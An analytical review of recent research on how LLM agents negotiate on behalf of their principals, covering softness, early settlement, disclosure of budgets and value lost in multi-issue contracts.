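An agent can be soft without ending the talks early. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game with a fixed length, so nobody could stop too soon. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. The players take turns proposing a trade, three times each, and the other two say whether they would accept it.

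The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, whom they paid according to how much they gained. They then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian agent. This agent assigns a probability to every set of values that the other players might have. It rules out the values that conflict with the trades those players accept or refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

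In the version with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible total gain and the language models up to 62%. The Bayesian agents captured between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game. People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left the other side a large gain, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most, and the other players often refused their proposals.

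Frequent refusals can be a good sign, because an offer that is usually refused can still have the higher expected gain. Suppose a player values blue chips at $0.20 each and offers five of them for three green ones. The player gains $0.50 if the trade goes through, and anyone who values a blue chip at more than $0.30 will accept. Asking for eight green chips instead raises the gain to $3.00, but only someone who values a blue chip at more than $0.80 will accept. With two possible partners, the smaller request succeeds 95% of the time and the larger one 40% of the time, so their expected gains are $0.48 and $1.19. If the larger request fails, the player has also learned something about the partners' values and can ask for less next time.

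GPT-4o's high acceptance rate is better evidence of softness than the number of rounds would be, but it doesn't show how much a principal would lose. Qian and colleagues never had the groups bargain with each other, so whatever one copy of GPT-4o gave away went to another copy. Both language models are from 2024. They tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

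### How far from the best possible play?

Claude Opus 4.6's scores on TERMS-Bench imply that the oracle of Zhang and colleagues, the best possible strategy against their simulated counterpart, captured about 90% of the surplus (0.69/0.76). A rational counterpart with similar patience would rarely give up that much. The simulated one does because it follows fixed formulas that the oracle knows. An agent that falls short of the oracle has therefore failed to fully exploit a predictable opponent, but it may not have settled sooner than a rational player would against a rational counterpart.

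The shortfall is still informative because it comes from price. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals, so they differed in the prices they agreed to.

A poor price may mean that the agent gave in, or that it misjudged how far the counterpart would go. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues run the same negotiation in three versions. In the first, the agent has to infer the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance from its offers and messages. In the second, the agent also receives the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to them. In the third, it receives the true values. If the agent does better in the second version than in the first, it had drawn poor conclusions from the offers and messages. If it knows the seller's floor and still pays well above it, the reason can't be a lack of information. That gap is the closest any of these studies comes to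 measuring softness directly, though it would also include planning errors. Zhang and colleagues found that the main weakness differed among the 13 models.

### Yale's 15,000 negotiations

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* relayed a university notice about a contest between five leading models. The notice named neither the models nor the winner. The study is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, an April paper by a mostly Yale-based team (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), whose numbers match those in the notice.

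The five models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released in 2025. Each one bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, 200 of which had no mutually beneficial price. The seller posted a price, the buyer replied, and they had at most ten rounds. Agents made formal offers separately from their messages, so it was clear which prices were binding.

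Bergemann and colleagues' summary of the results describes the top model's strategy without naming the model. As a seller, it opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions until the deal closed. It had the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. As a buyer, the most accommodating model, which was cautious and conceded quickly, had the lowest surplus share and closed the fewest deals. The researchers attribute these results to price discrimination. Patient sellers discovered how much each buyer would pay, and buyers that conceded quickly revealed it themselves.

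This explains the prices better than the deal rates. A buyer that raises its offers quickly should enter the bargaining zone sooner and reach more agreements, yet the accommodating model reached fewer. With only five models, a third factor could easily account for the pattern. The accommodating model may have been a weaker negotiator that also gave up more often.

Two features of the design also favoured firmness. First, the system prompt advised every agent to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave when appropriate. The contest therefore measured how well the models followed this advice, not how they behave by default. Second, the researchers always set the seller's floor at 60% to 90% of the lowest price in the product's history, which is lower than real sellers tend to accept. If a product had sold for between $100 and $200, the floor would be between $60 and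 $90. Agents could look up the historical prices, but a buyer that took them as a guide to a fair deal would have paid too much.

The models in Bergemann and colleagues' contest rarely accepted bad deals, although the researchers motivate their work by saying that frontier models fail to walk away. When no worthwhile price existed, buyers accepted a losing one in at most 0.4% of negotiations and sellers in at most 2.3%. The prompt required each agent to check its profit before accepting, which probably helped.

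The result agrees with findings about people. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less, and an experiment in which neural networks trained on eBay's records did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. People on eBay evidently settle too soon as well, so an agent that only matches them isn't bargaining optimally.

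### Good deals that agents miss

Agents sometimes miss profitable deals, even in games where no single party can veto a deal among many, which suggests they are not eager to agree on any terms. But researchers can overstate how often this happens. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models in 30 negotiations per condition, with Rubinstein's solution as the benchmark. Their first count suggested that agents talking freely failed to reach a deal far more often than agents restricted to a fixed format for offers and replies. Much of the gap arose because software had failed to recognise agreements in the transcripts. After they corrected this for one model, its deal rate when talking freely was about 97%, and the other model's was 93.3%. With the fixed format, both models always reached a deal.

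With the format, therefore, only one more negotiation out of 30 succeeded for one model and two more for the other, which could easily be chance. In a harder task, three parties had to divide a set of goods. They succeeded only 4.2% of the time, and Albayaydh and Zhao report the task as a failed experiment.

Their auction gives another reason not to infer rational play from a good result. In this auction, a bidder's best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. With both models, the bidder who valued the item most always won, but one model bid its true value every time and the other did so in only 3.3% of trials.

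### Which agents settle too soon?

The charge of premature agreement fits best where an agent could deal with several counterparts. In Microsoft's market, the customers' agents mostly bought from whichever business answered first. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes the same fault in sellers. In its setup, one seller negotiates with several buyers at once through separate private channels, and has to find the buyer who values the item most before putting much effort into the price. General-purpose models tended to close as many deals as possible, which reduced the total surplus.

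Finding the right buyer can matter more than haggling well. Suppose three people want the laptop, and each one's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between $400 and $600. The highest ceiling is $550 on average, while the first person to reply has an average ceiling of $500. A seller's agent that commits to the first acceptable buyer gives up an average of $50 of surplus before bargaining starts, and it can't recover that by bargaining harder.

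When agents negotiate with a single counterpart, it is mainly the weaker models that settle too soon. Qwen3-32B, for example, closed many deals in the first round of the supply-chain game. Baseline models also signed many contracts that lost one side money. The most capable models in the same game took more than twice the number of rounds recommended in theory.

When strong models haggle over a single price, there is better evidence that they gain too little from the rounds they use than that they settle too soon. TERMS-Bench found this even among models that closed nearly every possible deal, and Alibaba's flagship model had the same problem when selling. Telling such an agent to negotiate for longer wouldn't necessarily help. It needs to ask for more at the start and concede less in each round.

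## How much does a soft agent cost its own principal?

In published tests, weak or soft agents have cost their principals anything from about 1% of the price to everything there was to gain. Some of these figures compare an agent's deal with the best one possible, and others compare it with the deal a stronger agent got, though that agent may be soft too. Few isolate the effect of softness, because an agent can also lose money by giving away information or haggling badly.

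### Turning a price into a score

For a buyer, the formula for outcome optimality is

(ceiling − price)/(ceiling − floor).

If the buyer will pay at most $600 for the laptop and the seller will accept no less than $400, a price of $540 gives the buyer a score of 60/200, or 0.3, and each tenth of a point is worth $20. If the seller's minimum were $580, a tenth of a point would be worth only $2, so a score near zero can reflect a large loss or a trivial one.

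Scores also can't go below zero. Paying $600 for the laptop, paying $650 and buying nothing all score 0, although paying $650 leaves the buyer $50 worse off than buying nothing. An agent that pays $500 nine times and $700 once averages 0.45, which implies a gain of $90 per purchase, but its actual average gain is $80.

For meetings, the formula replaces money with the value the user places on each time slot. If the user values three possible slots at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the slot valued at 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 0.57.

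### Three ways to pay $580

Suppose three buyers' agents each pay $580 for the laptop, and the seller would have taken $500 from any of them. The first agent accepts $580 as soon as the seller asks for it, although a single counteroffer would have lowered the price. The second mentions that its client can pay up to $600, and the seller stops conceding. The third reveals nothing and makes five counteroffers, but it starts at $550 and raises its offers faster than the seller lowers the price.

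All three agents score 0.1, but only the one that accepted immediately agreed too soon. More patience would have helped that agent, but it would do little for the one that had already revealed its limit, and the one that concedes in every round may do even worse if it keeps talking. You can't tell from the price whether an agent accepted too soon, revealed too much or bargained without skill. To find out, you need a record of the conversation or, better, an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

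### Meetings and purchases

SocialReasoning-Bench, which Microsoft published in May 2026, has two kinds of task. In the calendar task, an assistant manages a user's calendar for one day and receives a meeting request from another person's agent. The assistant knows how much its user values each slot. The other agent has exactly the opposite preferences, so any gain for one side is a loss for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the other agent always begins by asking for a time when the user is busy. In the marketplace task, a buyer's agent haggles with a seller over a single product.

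Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before they acted. Gemini 3 Flash always played the counterpart. Microsoft tested each model with a basic prompt, which only described the agent's role and tools, and a defensive prompt, which also told it to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome. Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, the documentation for the software, lists such guidance as separate options for checking information before acting, persisting on the user's behalf and maximising the user's outcome. The software gives the agent none of this guidance by default.

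The agents booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every purchase, so they would have scored almost perfectly on a test that only checked whether they finished the job. But all four models scored at or near zero as buyers, meaning their users paid close to the most they were willing to pay. The agents did better with meetings but still scored below the midpoint on average.

The defensive prompt helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases. It barely affected GPT-4.1, and the other two models fell in between. For the laptop, 0.12 of the $200 surplus is $24. A buyer whose agent had been paying the full $600 would now pay $576, and the seller would still get $176 of the surplus.

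The purchase scores are not a reliable forecast of what these models would cost someone in a real shop. In August, Hua and colleagues, also at Microsoft, used an adapted version of the marketplace task. GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.985, equivalent to laptop prices of $439 and $403. GPT-4.1 had scored near zero in May, so something in the original set-up, perhaps the seller or the prompt, must have put the buyers at a disadvantage.

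### Careless agents and diligent ones

Microsoft combines the outcome score with its due diligence score, which compares an agent's decisions with those of a model advocate, to sort every task into one of four groups:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or higher | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

Almost all of GPT-4.1's purchases were negligent, while most of the other three models' purchases were ineffective. Microsoft attributes the ineffective purchases to a lack of capability rather than care, which suggests that those three models did not simply agree too early.

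The diligence score can't entirely rule out premature agreement, because it gives every decision equal weight. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, gets nine right and then accepts $590 when one more counteroffer would have brought the price down to $520. Its diligence score is 0.9, but its one mistake costs $70. It would also help to know how well the model advocate does against this seller. If the advocate's outcome is also near zero, an agent could match its decisions and still get a poor deal.

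The same models were much better at scheduling. GPT-4.1 was robust in 63% of the calendar tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 90%. In one case, GPT-4.1 proposed its user's favourite time, refused a slot that clashed with another meeting, and held out for the second-best option. In another, it accepted the first slot offered without checking and double-booked its user.

The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with an average below the midpoint. An agent that scores at least 0.5 in nine out of ten tasks averages at least 0.45, so Gemini 3 Flash must have repeatedly scored almost exactly at the midpoint, unless the two results come from different prompts.

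Microsoft also tested counterparts that tried to manipulate the agent. Calendar scores dropped substantially for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when they engaged with one. Purchase scores barely changed because they were already near the minimum.

Some users would be happy with a low calendar score. Someone meeting a senior executive may prefer an inconvenient time to an argument about it, and Microsoft acknowledges that its measures don't account for such relationships. This is a less convincing defense of a low score in a one-off purchase from a stranger.

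### What a weaker agent cost Anthropic's employees

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, so the losses are in dollars. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack.

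The 186 deals come from one of four markets that Anthropic ran in parallel with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't learn which market was real until they had completed a survey.

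This design let Anthropic estimate how the price of the same item changed with the model:

| Comparison | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Selling the same item | $2.68 more |
| Buying the same item | $2.45 less |
| 44 items sold by each model in a different mixed market | $3.64 more |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |

All four differences are statistically significant. The average price was $20.05, so the first two differences are 13% of that for sellers and 12% for buyers. In the real market, each person made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Haiku would cost a person about $14, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make.

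The gaps are much larger for some items. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike to another Opus agent for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. The asking price accounts for $20 of the $30 difference, so Haiku had probably lost much of the money before anybody made an offer, which I'd call poor bargaining rather than premature agreement.

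The comparison between models doesn't show how soft either of them was. Opus may also have given money away, which in an all-Opus market would have gone to another participant. The agents also didn't make deals at random, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its higher price reflects better search rather than firmer haggling. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility.

### Losses that principals don't notice

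After the trading, Anthropic asked participants how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.2 points higher than Haiku users did, also on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be chance.

Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The difference isn't significant either. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for it to reach the usual threshold. People may have noticed the disadvantage a little, but the sample was too small to detect that reliably.

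Even so, these participants had a better chance of noticing than a real customer would, because they saw all four sets of results side by side and a customer sees only one. A buyer whose agent pays $580 for the laptop knows that the price is below the $600 limit and may be pleased to have gained $20, but can't tell from the result that the seller would have accepted $400. In the tests with inflated opening prices, too, the agents often reported more satisfaction on their questionnaires after a worse deal.

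People were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, not just prices, and someone who got the right snowboard may reasonably not care about $3. The survey is therefore better evidence that people can't detect bad prices than that bad prices don't harm them. Harm that goes unnoticed in one purchase can still add up over hundreds, and a firm would see little sign of it in satisfaction ratings.

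### Asking for a tougher agent

Some employees wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted a tough agent, and one participant told Claude to negotiate hard and "lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

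The data on buyers are too noisy to support Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval in which buyers with aggressive instructions paid from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more per item. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus as their agent. Participants also chose their own instructions, so aggressive buyers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra did find an effect of prompting.

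### When the agent knows the budget

A budget can also make an agent less careful with money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest possible price and one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

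Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the largest and smallest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Once the budget covered the retail price, agents tended to accept the first price within it, which Zhu and colleagues call early settlement. Part of the gap exists because a small budget rules out bad deals that a larger one permits. A buyer with $500, for example, can only get a $600 laptop at a discount of at least 17%. Comparing the retail budget with the budget 20% above it avoids this problem, because neither forces a discount.

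With the largest budget, some buyers paid more than the retail price, even though they knew that price. In the transcripts the researchers examined, this often began when the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The prompt had told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did. The seller then raised its price toward that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting. Patience alone would not have prevented this, because the buyers had given the seller a higher anchor than the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

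Buyer agents sometimes also exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B did so 11.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 6.3% and Qwen2.5-14B 4.8%, while the other six models stayed at or below 3%. No model exceeded a budget that covered the retail price, so this affected only users with smaller budgets. Seller agents sometimes sold below cost, as Qwen2.5-7B did 7.9% of the time. These are failures to obey a limit rather than soft bargaining, and outcome optimality would not show how much they cost.

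Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much a weak agent costs its principal against a strong one. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the strong agent and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, buyers using GPT-3.5 or one of the two Qwen models paid about 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. Sellers using those models received 7% to 14% less from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the results mostly reflect real estate.

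These percentages understate what the weak sellers lost because they are measured against the price rather than the seller's surplus. If the laptop's price falls by 14%, from $500 to $430, the seller's surplus over the $400 floor falls by 70%, from $100 to $30.

In that experiment, the seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, Opus was worth nearly as much to buyers as to sellers. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gaps matters more than the models' ranking.

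### The price of one sentence

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured the cost of disclosure directly. Its SovereignNegotiation-Bench contains 1,764 scenarios in which an agent handles a refund, medical bill, rent increase or similar matter for someone. The agent knows its principal's limit and some private facts. It can show documents to the other side, ask its principal for permission, or ask for a supervisor.

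The counterpart follows fixed rules. It opens with a poor offer and moves part of the way toward its own limit each time the agent refuses or makes a counteroffer. Relevant evidence or a request for a supervisor can improve that limit. But if the agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the counterpart offers those terms and makes no further concessions.

A careful program that Liu wrote for this environment captured 70% of the surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the principal's limit and changed nothing else, the program captured none. In the laptop example, the principal would lose $140 from that disclosure.

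The size of this loss follows from the counterpart's rules. Liu describes those rules as harsher than the behaviour of today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. If a seller exploits the buyer's disclosure only half the time, the expected cost of the disclosure falls to $70. It probably won't fall to zero, because the sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did use the budgets buyers revealed.

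Liu also added the sentence to the first messages of two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. When a negotiation ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and the model had not revealed its limit on its own, Gemma lost 0.30 of the surplus by including it, and Qwen lost 0.32. Both lost less than the careful program because they were already getting less of the surplus without the sentence. Across all scenarios where a deal was possible, the average loss was smaller, at 0.21 for Gemma and 0.12 for Qwen, partly because the models had often disclosed their limit on their own.

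Across 17 open-weight models, agents revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and accepted terms beyond that limit in 1% to 26%. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it, so a model can reliably obey a limit and still fail to keep it secret.

One of Liu's transcripts concerns an internet bill. The company offers a credit of $140. In its first reply, the agent asks for $165 but adds that its client will file a formal complaint unless they agree "at or above $145". They settle at $145. The agent had revealed the lowest credit it would accept, but an observer who saw only the offers might think it had dropped its demand too quickly.

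Disclosure often comes with weak offers. In the adapted marketplace task, Hua and colleagues' small buyer model, before any special training, revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and its average opening offer was 95.6% of its ceiling. For the laptop, that would mean opening at $574, so the buyer would score only 0.13 even if it kept its limit secret and the seller accepted at once.

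### How much is left after disclosure?

Liu's results suggest that keeping the principal's limit secret is not enough to secure a good share of the surplus. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model with the best overall record, revealed its principal's limit in 2% of negotiations. It reached a deal in 82%, the same share as the careful program, but captured only 32% of the surplus, compared with the program's 70%.

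The two deal rates match, so Gemma's shortfall must come mainly from the terms of its deals. Revealing the limit can explain very little of the shortfall.

That leaves accepting too soon and bargaining without skill, which can be hard to separate. When an institution claimed that its offer was final, Gemma asked for a supervisor 56% of the time. The careful program always asked, and this always made a better offer possible. An agent that takes the "final" offer has agreed too soon, but repeating its demand would not have helped much, because the desk ignored evidence until someone escalated the case. The agent's instructions listed escalation as an available move. Liu wrote the program knowing how the scenarios worked, so that knowledge may explain part of the gap between its 70% and Gemma's result.

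## Can one quick agreement cost both principals?

A quick agreement can leave both principals worse off, but not through the price alone. If the laptop sells for $580 instead of $500, the seller gains the $80 that the buyer loses.

Both principals can still lose if they don't reach a deal, or reach it so late that the delay cancels the gains. Soft agents rarely cause this. Bargaining too hard more often does, as *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price, and a matched pair could trade only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price. When every agent knew exactly what the others could pay or accept, and not just how they ranked, the sellers asked for more and most buyers bid less. With Claude Opus 5.5 in all six roles, the share of possible gains achieved fell from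 94.6% to 64.1%. Most of the loss came from pairs that could have traded profitably but named incompatible prices.

Both sides can also lose by dealing with the wrong partner. Suppose two people are selling laptops, one light and one powerful, and neither will take less than $400. One buyer would pay up to $600 for the light laptop and $500 for the powerful one, and the other buyer would pay the reverse. If each buyer settles with the wrong seller at $450, each of the four people gains $50. If they had searched longer and traded with the right partner at $500, each would have gained $100. The agents in Microsoft's simulated market risked this kind of loss because they mostly bought from whoever answered first.

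Most of the evidence on joint losses concerns contracts with several terms. In these negotiations, two agents can find the right partner, agree quickly and split everything evenly, but still waste much of the value.

### Two issues, split down the middle

Suppose the laptop's buyer and seller have agreed on a price but not on when to hand over the laptop or when to pay. Each could happen at any time between today and ten days from now. The buyer wants early delivery and late payment, and the seller wants late delivery and early payment. Getting its best delivery date instead of its worst is worth $80 to the buyer and $20 to the seller, while the same change in the payment date is worth $20 to the buyer and $80 to the seller. Each of these values is spread evenly over the ten days.

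If they split the difference on both issues, the buyer gets the laptop in five days and pays in five days. The buyer gains $40 from the delivery date and $10 from the payment date, and the seller gains $10 and $40, so each gains $50. If they swap the laptop for the money today, each gets its way on the issue it values more and gains $80. Splitting the difference therefore costs each of them $30.

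Let *a* be the fraction of the delivery issue that goes the buyer's way, and *b* the fraction of the payment issue. The buyer then gains 80*a* + 20*b*, the seller gains 20(1 − *a*) + 80(1 − *b*), and together they gain

100 + 60(*a* − *b*).

Whenever *a* and *b* are equal, the total is $100. A tougher agent for the buyer could win 70% of both issues, leaving the buyer with $70 and the seller with $30, but even this buyer would have done better with the trade. Bargaining harder on each issue separately therefore doesn't recover the value lost by splitting the difference.

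Two agents can reach the best deal without much haggling if each concedes freely on the issue that matters least to its principal. Starting from the even split, the buyer could agree to pay today, which would cost the buyer $10 and gain the seller $40. If the seller then agreed to deliver today, it would lose $10 and the buyer would gain $40. But if the buyer's agent accepts delivery in five days instead of today and gets nothing in return, the buyer loses $40 and the seller gains only $10, a combined loss of $30.

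Neither principal would have an obvious reason to complain about the even split, since both got half of what they wanted on each issue. Each one's gain is halfway between the worst and best possible outcomes, so an evaluator measuring outcome optimality would score both agents at 0.5. That would be a perfectly even result in a price negotiation, but here both could have scored 0.8.

### Lose-lose agreements

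Psychologists use the term "lose-lose agreement" for a deal like this, which both people accept although another available deal would have been better for both. A common explanation is that negotiators assume a "fixed pie", in which anything the other side wants must come at their expense. Someone who believes this sees no reason to ask which issues the other side cares about most, and a compromise on every issue looks like the fairest result.

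The assumption can leave both sides worse off even when their preferences don't conflict. The laptop's buyer and seller might both prefer to meet at the station, but if each assumes the other would rather meet elsewhere, they may settle on a place that suits neither.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) tested agents on negotiations with one compatible issue, on which both sides wanted the same thing. The 160 pairs agreed 96.2% of the time, after about six turns on average. The transcripts look competent, with agents exchanging packages and making concessions, but the average deal wasted 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together. Only about 23% of deals gave both sides what they wanted on the compatible issue, no better than a baseline package for the same scenario. Overall, the deals wasted 3.7 percentage points less than the baseline, so the agents found some of the value on the other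 issues.

Only 0.7% of the deals lay exactly on the Pareto frontier, but with several issues a deal can miss the frontier by a trivial amount. The 20.5% loss is a better guide to how much the principals missed out on.

The paper compares the missed compatible issue to the "incompatibility bias", people's tendency to see a conflict where their interests match. People may miss a shared interest partly because they feel competitive, which is an unlikely reason for a language model. Similar results don't establish a similar cause, since an agent that never discusses the issue will miss the shared interest whatever it assumes about the other side. Deception explains little of the loss. Agents that disclosed their preferences honestly wasted 19.5% of the value and those that disclosed them strategically wasted 21.6%, a difference that could be chance.

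### Contracts with delivery dates, leases and return policies

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest test of such contracts, a benchmark called AgenticPay with 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. An apartment contract, for example, covers the lease and utilities as well as the rent. Each agent knows the monetary value of every term to its own principal, but not to the other side. The agents exchange messages and full draft contracts for up to 20 rounds, and they reach a deal when both propose the same contract.

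The buyer's gain from a contract is what the product is worth to the buyer, minus the price, plus the value of the other terms to the buyer. The seller's gain is the price, minus the seller's cost, plus the value of those terms to the seller. When Liu and colleagues add the two gains, the price cancels out, so only the other terms can change the total. The price can still compensate whichever side concedes on a term.

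Suppose each extra month on a lease is worth $30 to the tenant and costs the landlord $10 in lost flexibility. The lease can run for six to twelve months, and they compromise on nine. Extending it to twelve would gain the tenant $90 and cost the landlord $30. If the tenant paid $60 more in total rent, both would be $30 better off than at nine months. The same reasoning applies to every continuous term in AgenticPay. Because each month or day has a constant value, the best choice is always at one end of the permitted range, and a midpoint is only as good if the two sides' valuations cancel out exactly.

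Real preferences are often less extreme. A tenant may care a lot about the first few months of security and little about the rest. Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts with values that level off in this way, and the deals were still far from the best possible.

In completed deals, the two sides together captured between 57% and 67% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the model. The share is lower over all tasks, with failures counted as zero:

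| Model on both sides | Average rounds | Ran out of time | Share of possible surplus, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 0.6% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.2 | 5.7% | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 3.2 | 8.2% | 29% |

Claude's deals came within 5% of the frontier 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4's. But many of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided. The two models were nearly level, at 8.5% and 8.1%, when deals also had to give the worse-off side at least about 28% of the possible surplus.

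Some negotiations seem to have failed more seriously, by producing no valid deal. Gemini's completed deals captured 67% of the surplus on average, but its average over all tasks was 54%, which implies that about a fifth of its tasks ended without a valid deal. Hardly any of them ran out of time, so in most of these failures the agents must have agreed on a contract that left one side worse off than no deal. By the same calculation, about half of InternVL3-38B's tasks produced no valid deal. Contracts that leave one side worse off are not lose-lose, because the other side may have done very well, but they result from agreeing without checking what all the terms add up to.

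Part of the shortfall in AgenticPay comes from choosing the wrong partner. Three-quarters of the tasks involve several buyers or sellers, and the benchmark compares each deal with the best one any pair could have made. But this can't be the main problem for Gemini, which captured only 58% of the surplus with one buyer and one seller, compared with 52% in the larger markets.

### Knowing what the other side wants

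If agents miss good trades because they don't know the other side's priorities, telling them should help. In some conditions of their car negotiation, Cosentino and colleagues gave the agent a prompt that listed which terms the other side considered critical, important or flexible, and advised it on how to use the list to its own advantage. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

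The agents understood the lists and identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly in their reasoning. Even agents without a list inferred some of these priorities from the conversation. The agents had more trouble using this knowledge. When only the seller had the list, it gave the buyer more of what the buyer wanted, and the Qwen buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal outcome. The seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, although this smaller change could be chance.

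These scores cover only completed deals. The failure rate also rose, from 13% to 22%. If failures count as zero, the buyer's average hardly changes, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The informed seller would then have hurt its own principal without helping the buyer's. But the increase in failures may be noise, and it did not recur with DeepSeek-R1.

The transcripts show that sellers lost value by making concessions for little in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preference in 63% to 91% of cases. The average price differed by less than $1,000 between sellers that gave way on the model or interior and sellers that didn't. More generally, when an agent moved toward what it thought the other side wanted, its offer usually gained it little or nothing on its own top priorities.

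Among 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. This is better evidence of anchoring than the correlation in NegotiationArena, because here every seller had the same permitted price range. Anchoring can also waste value here, because the agents care about price to different degrees. A buyer who cares little about price should pay more in return for the terms it wants, and that can't happen if the opening figure decides the price.

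Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade. Before each offer, both had to name something to concede, something to demand in return and a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The table shows the average distance from the final contract to the Pareto frontier, where lower is better.

| Model | Knows other side's priorities? | No trade plan | Trade plan |
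|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No | 0.084 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 0.109 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.074 | 0.066 |

The trade plan made no clear difference. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance on its old car. The seller offered to include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible exchange by itself, but the seller's undid the buyer's, and the two agents got no closer to a package both would prefer.

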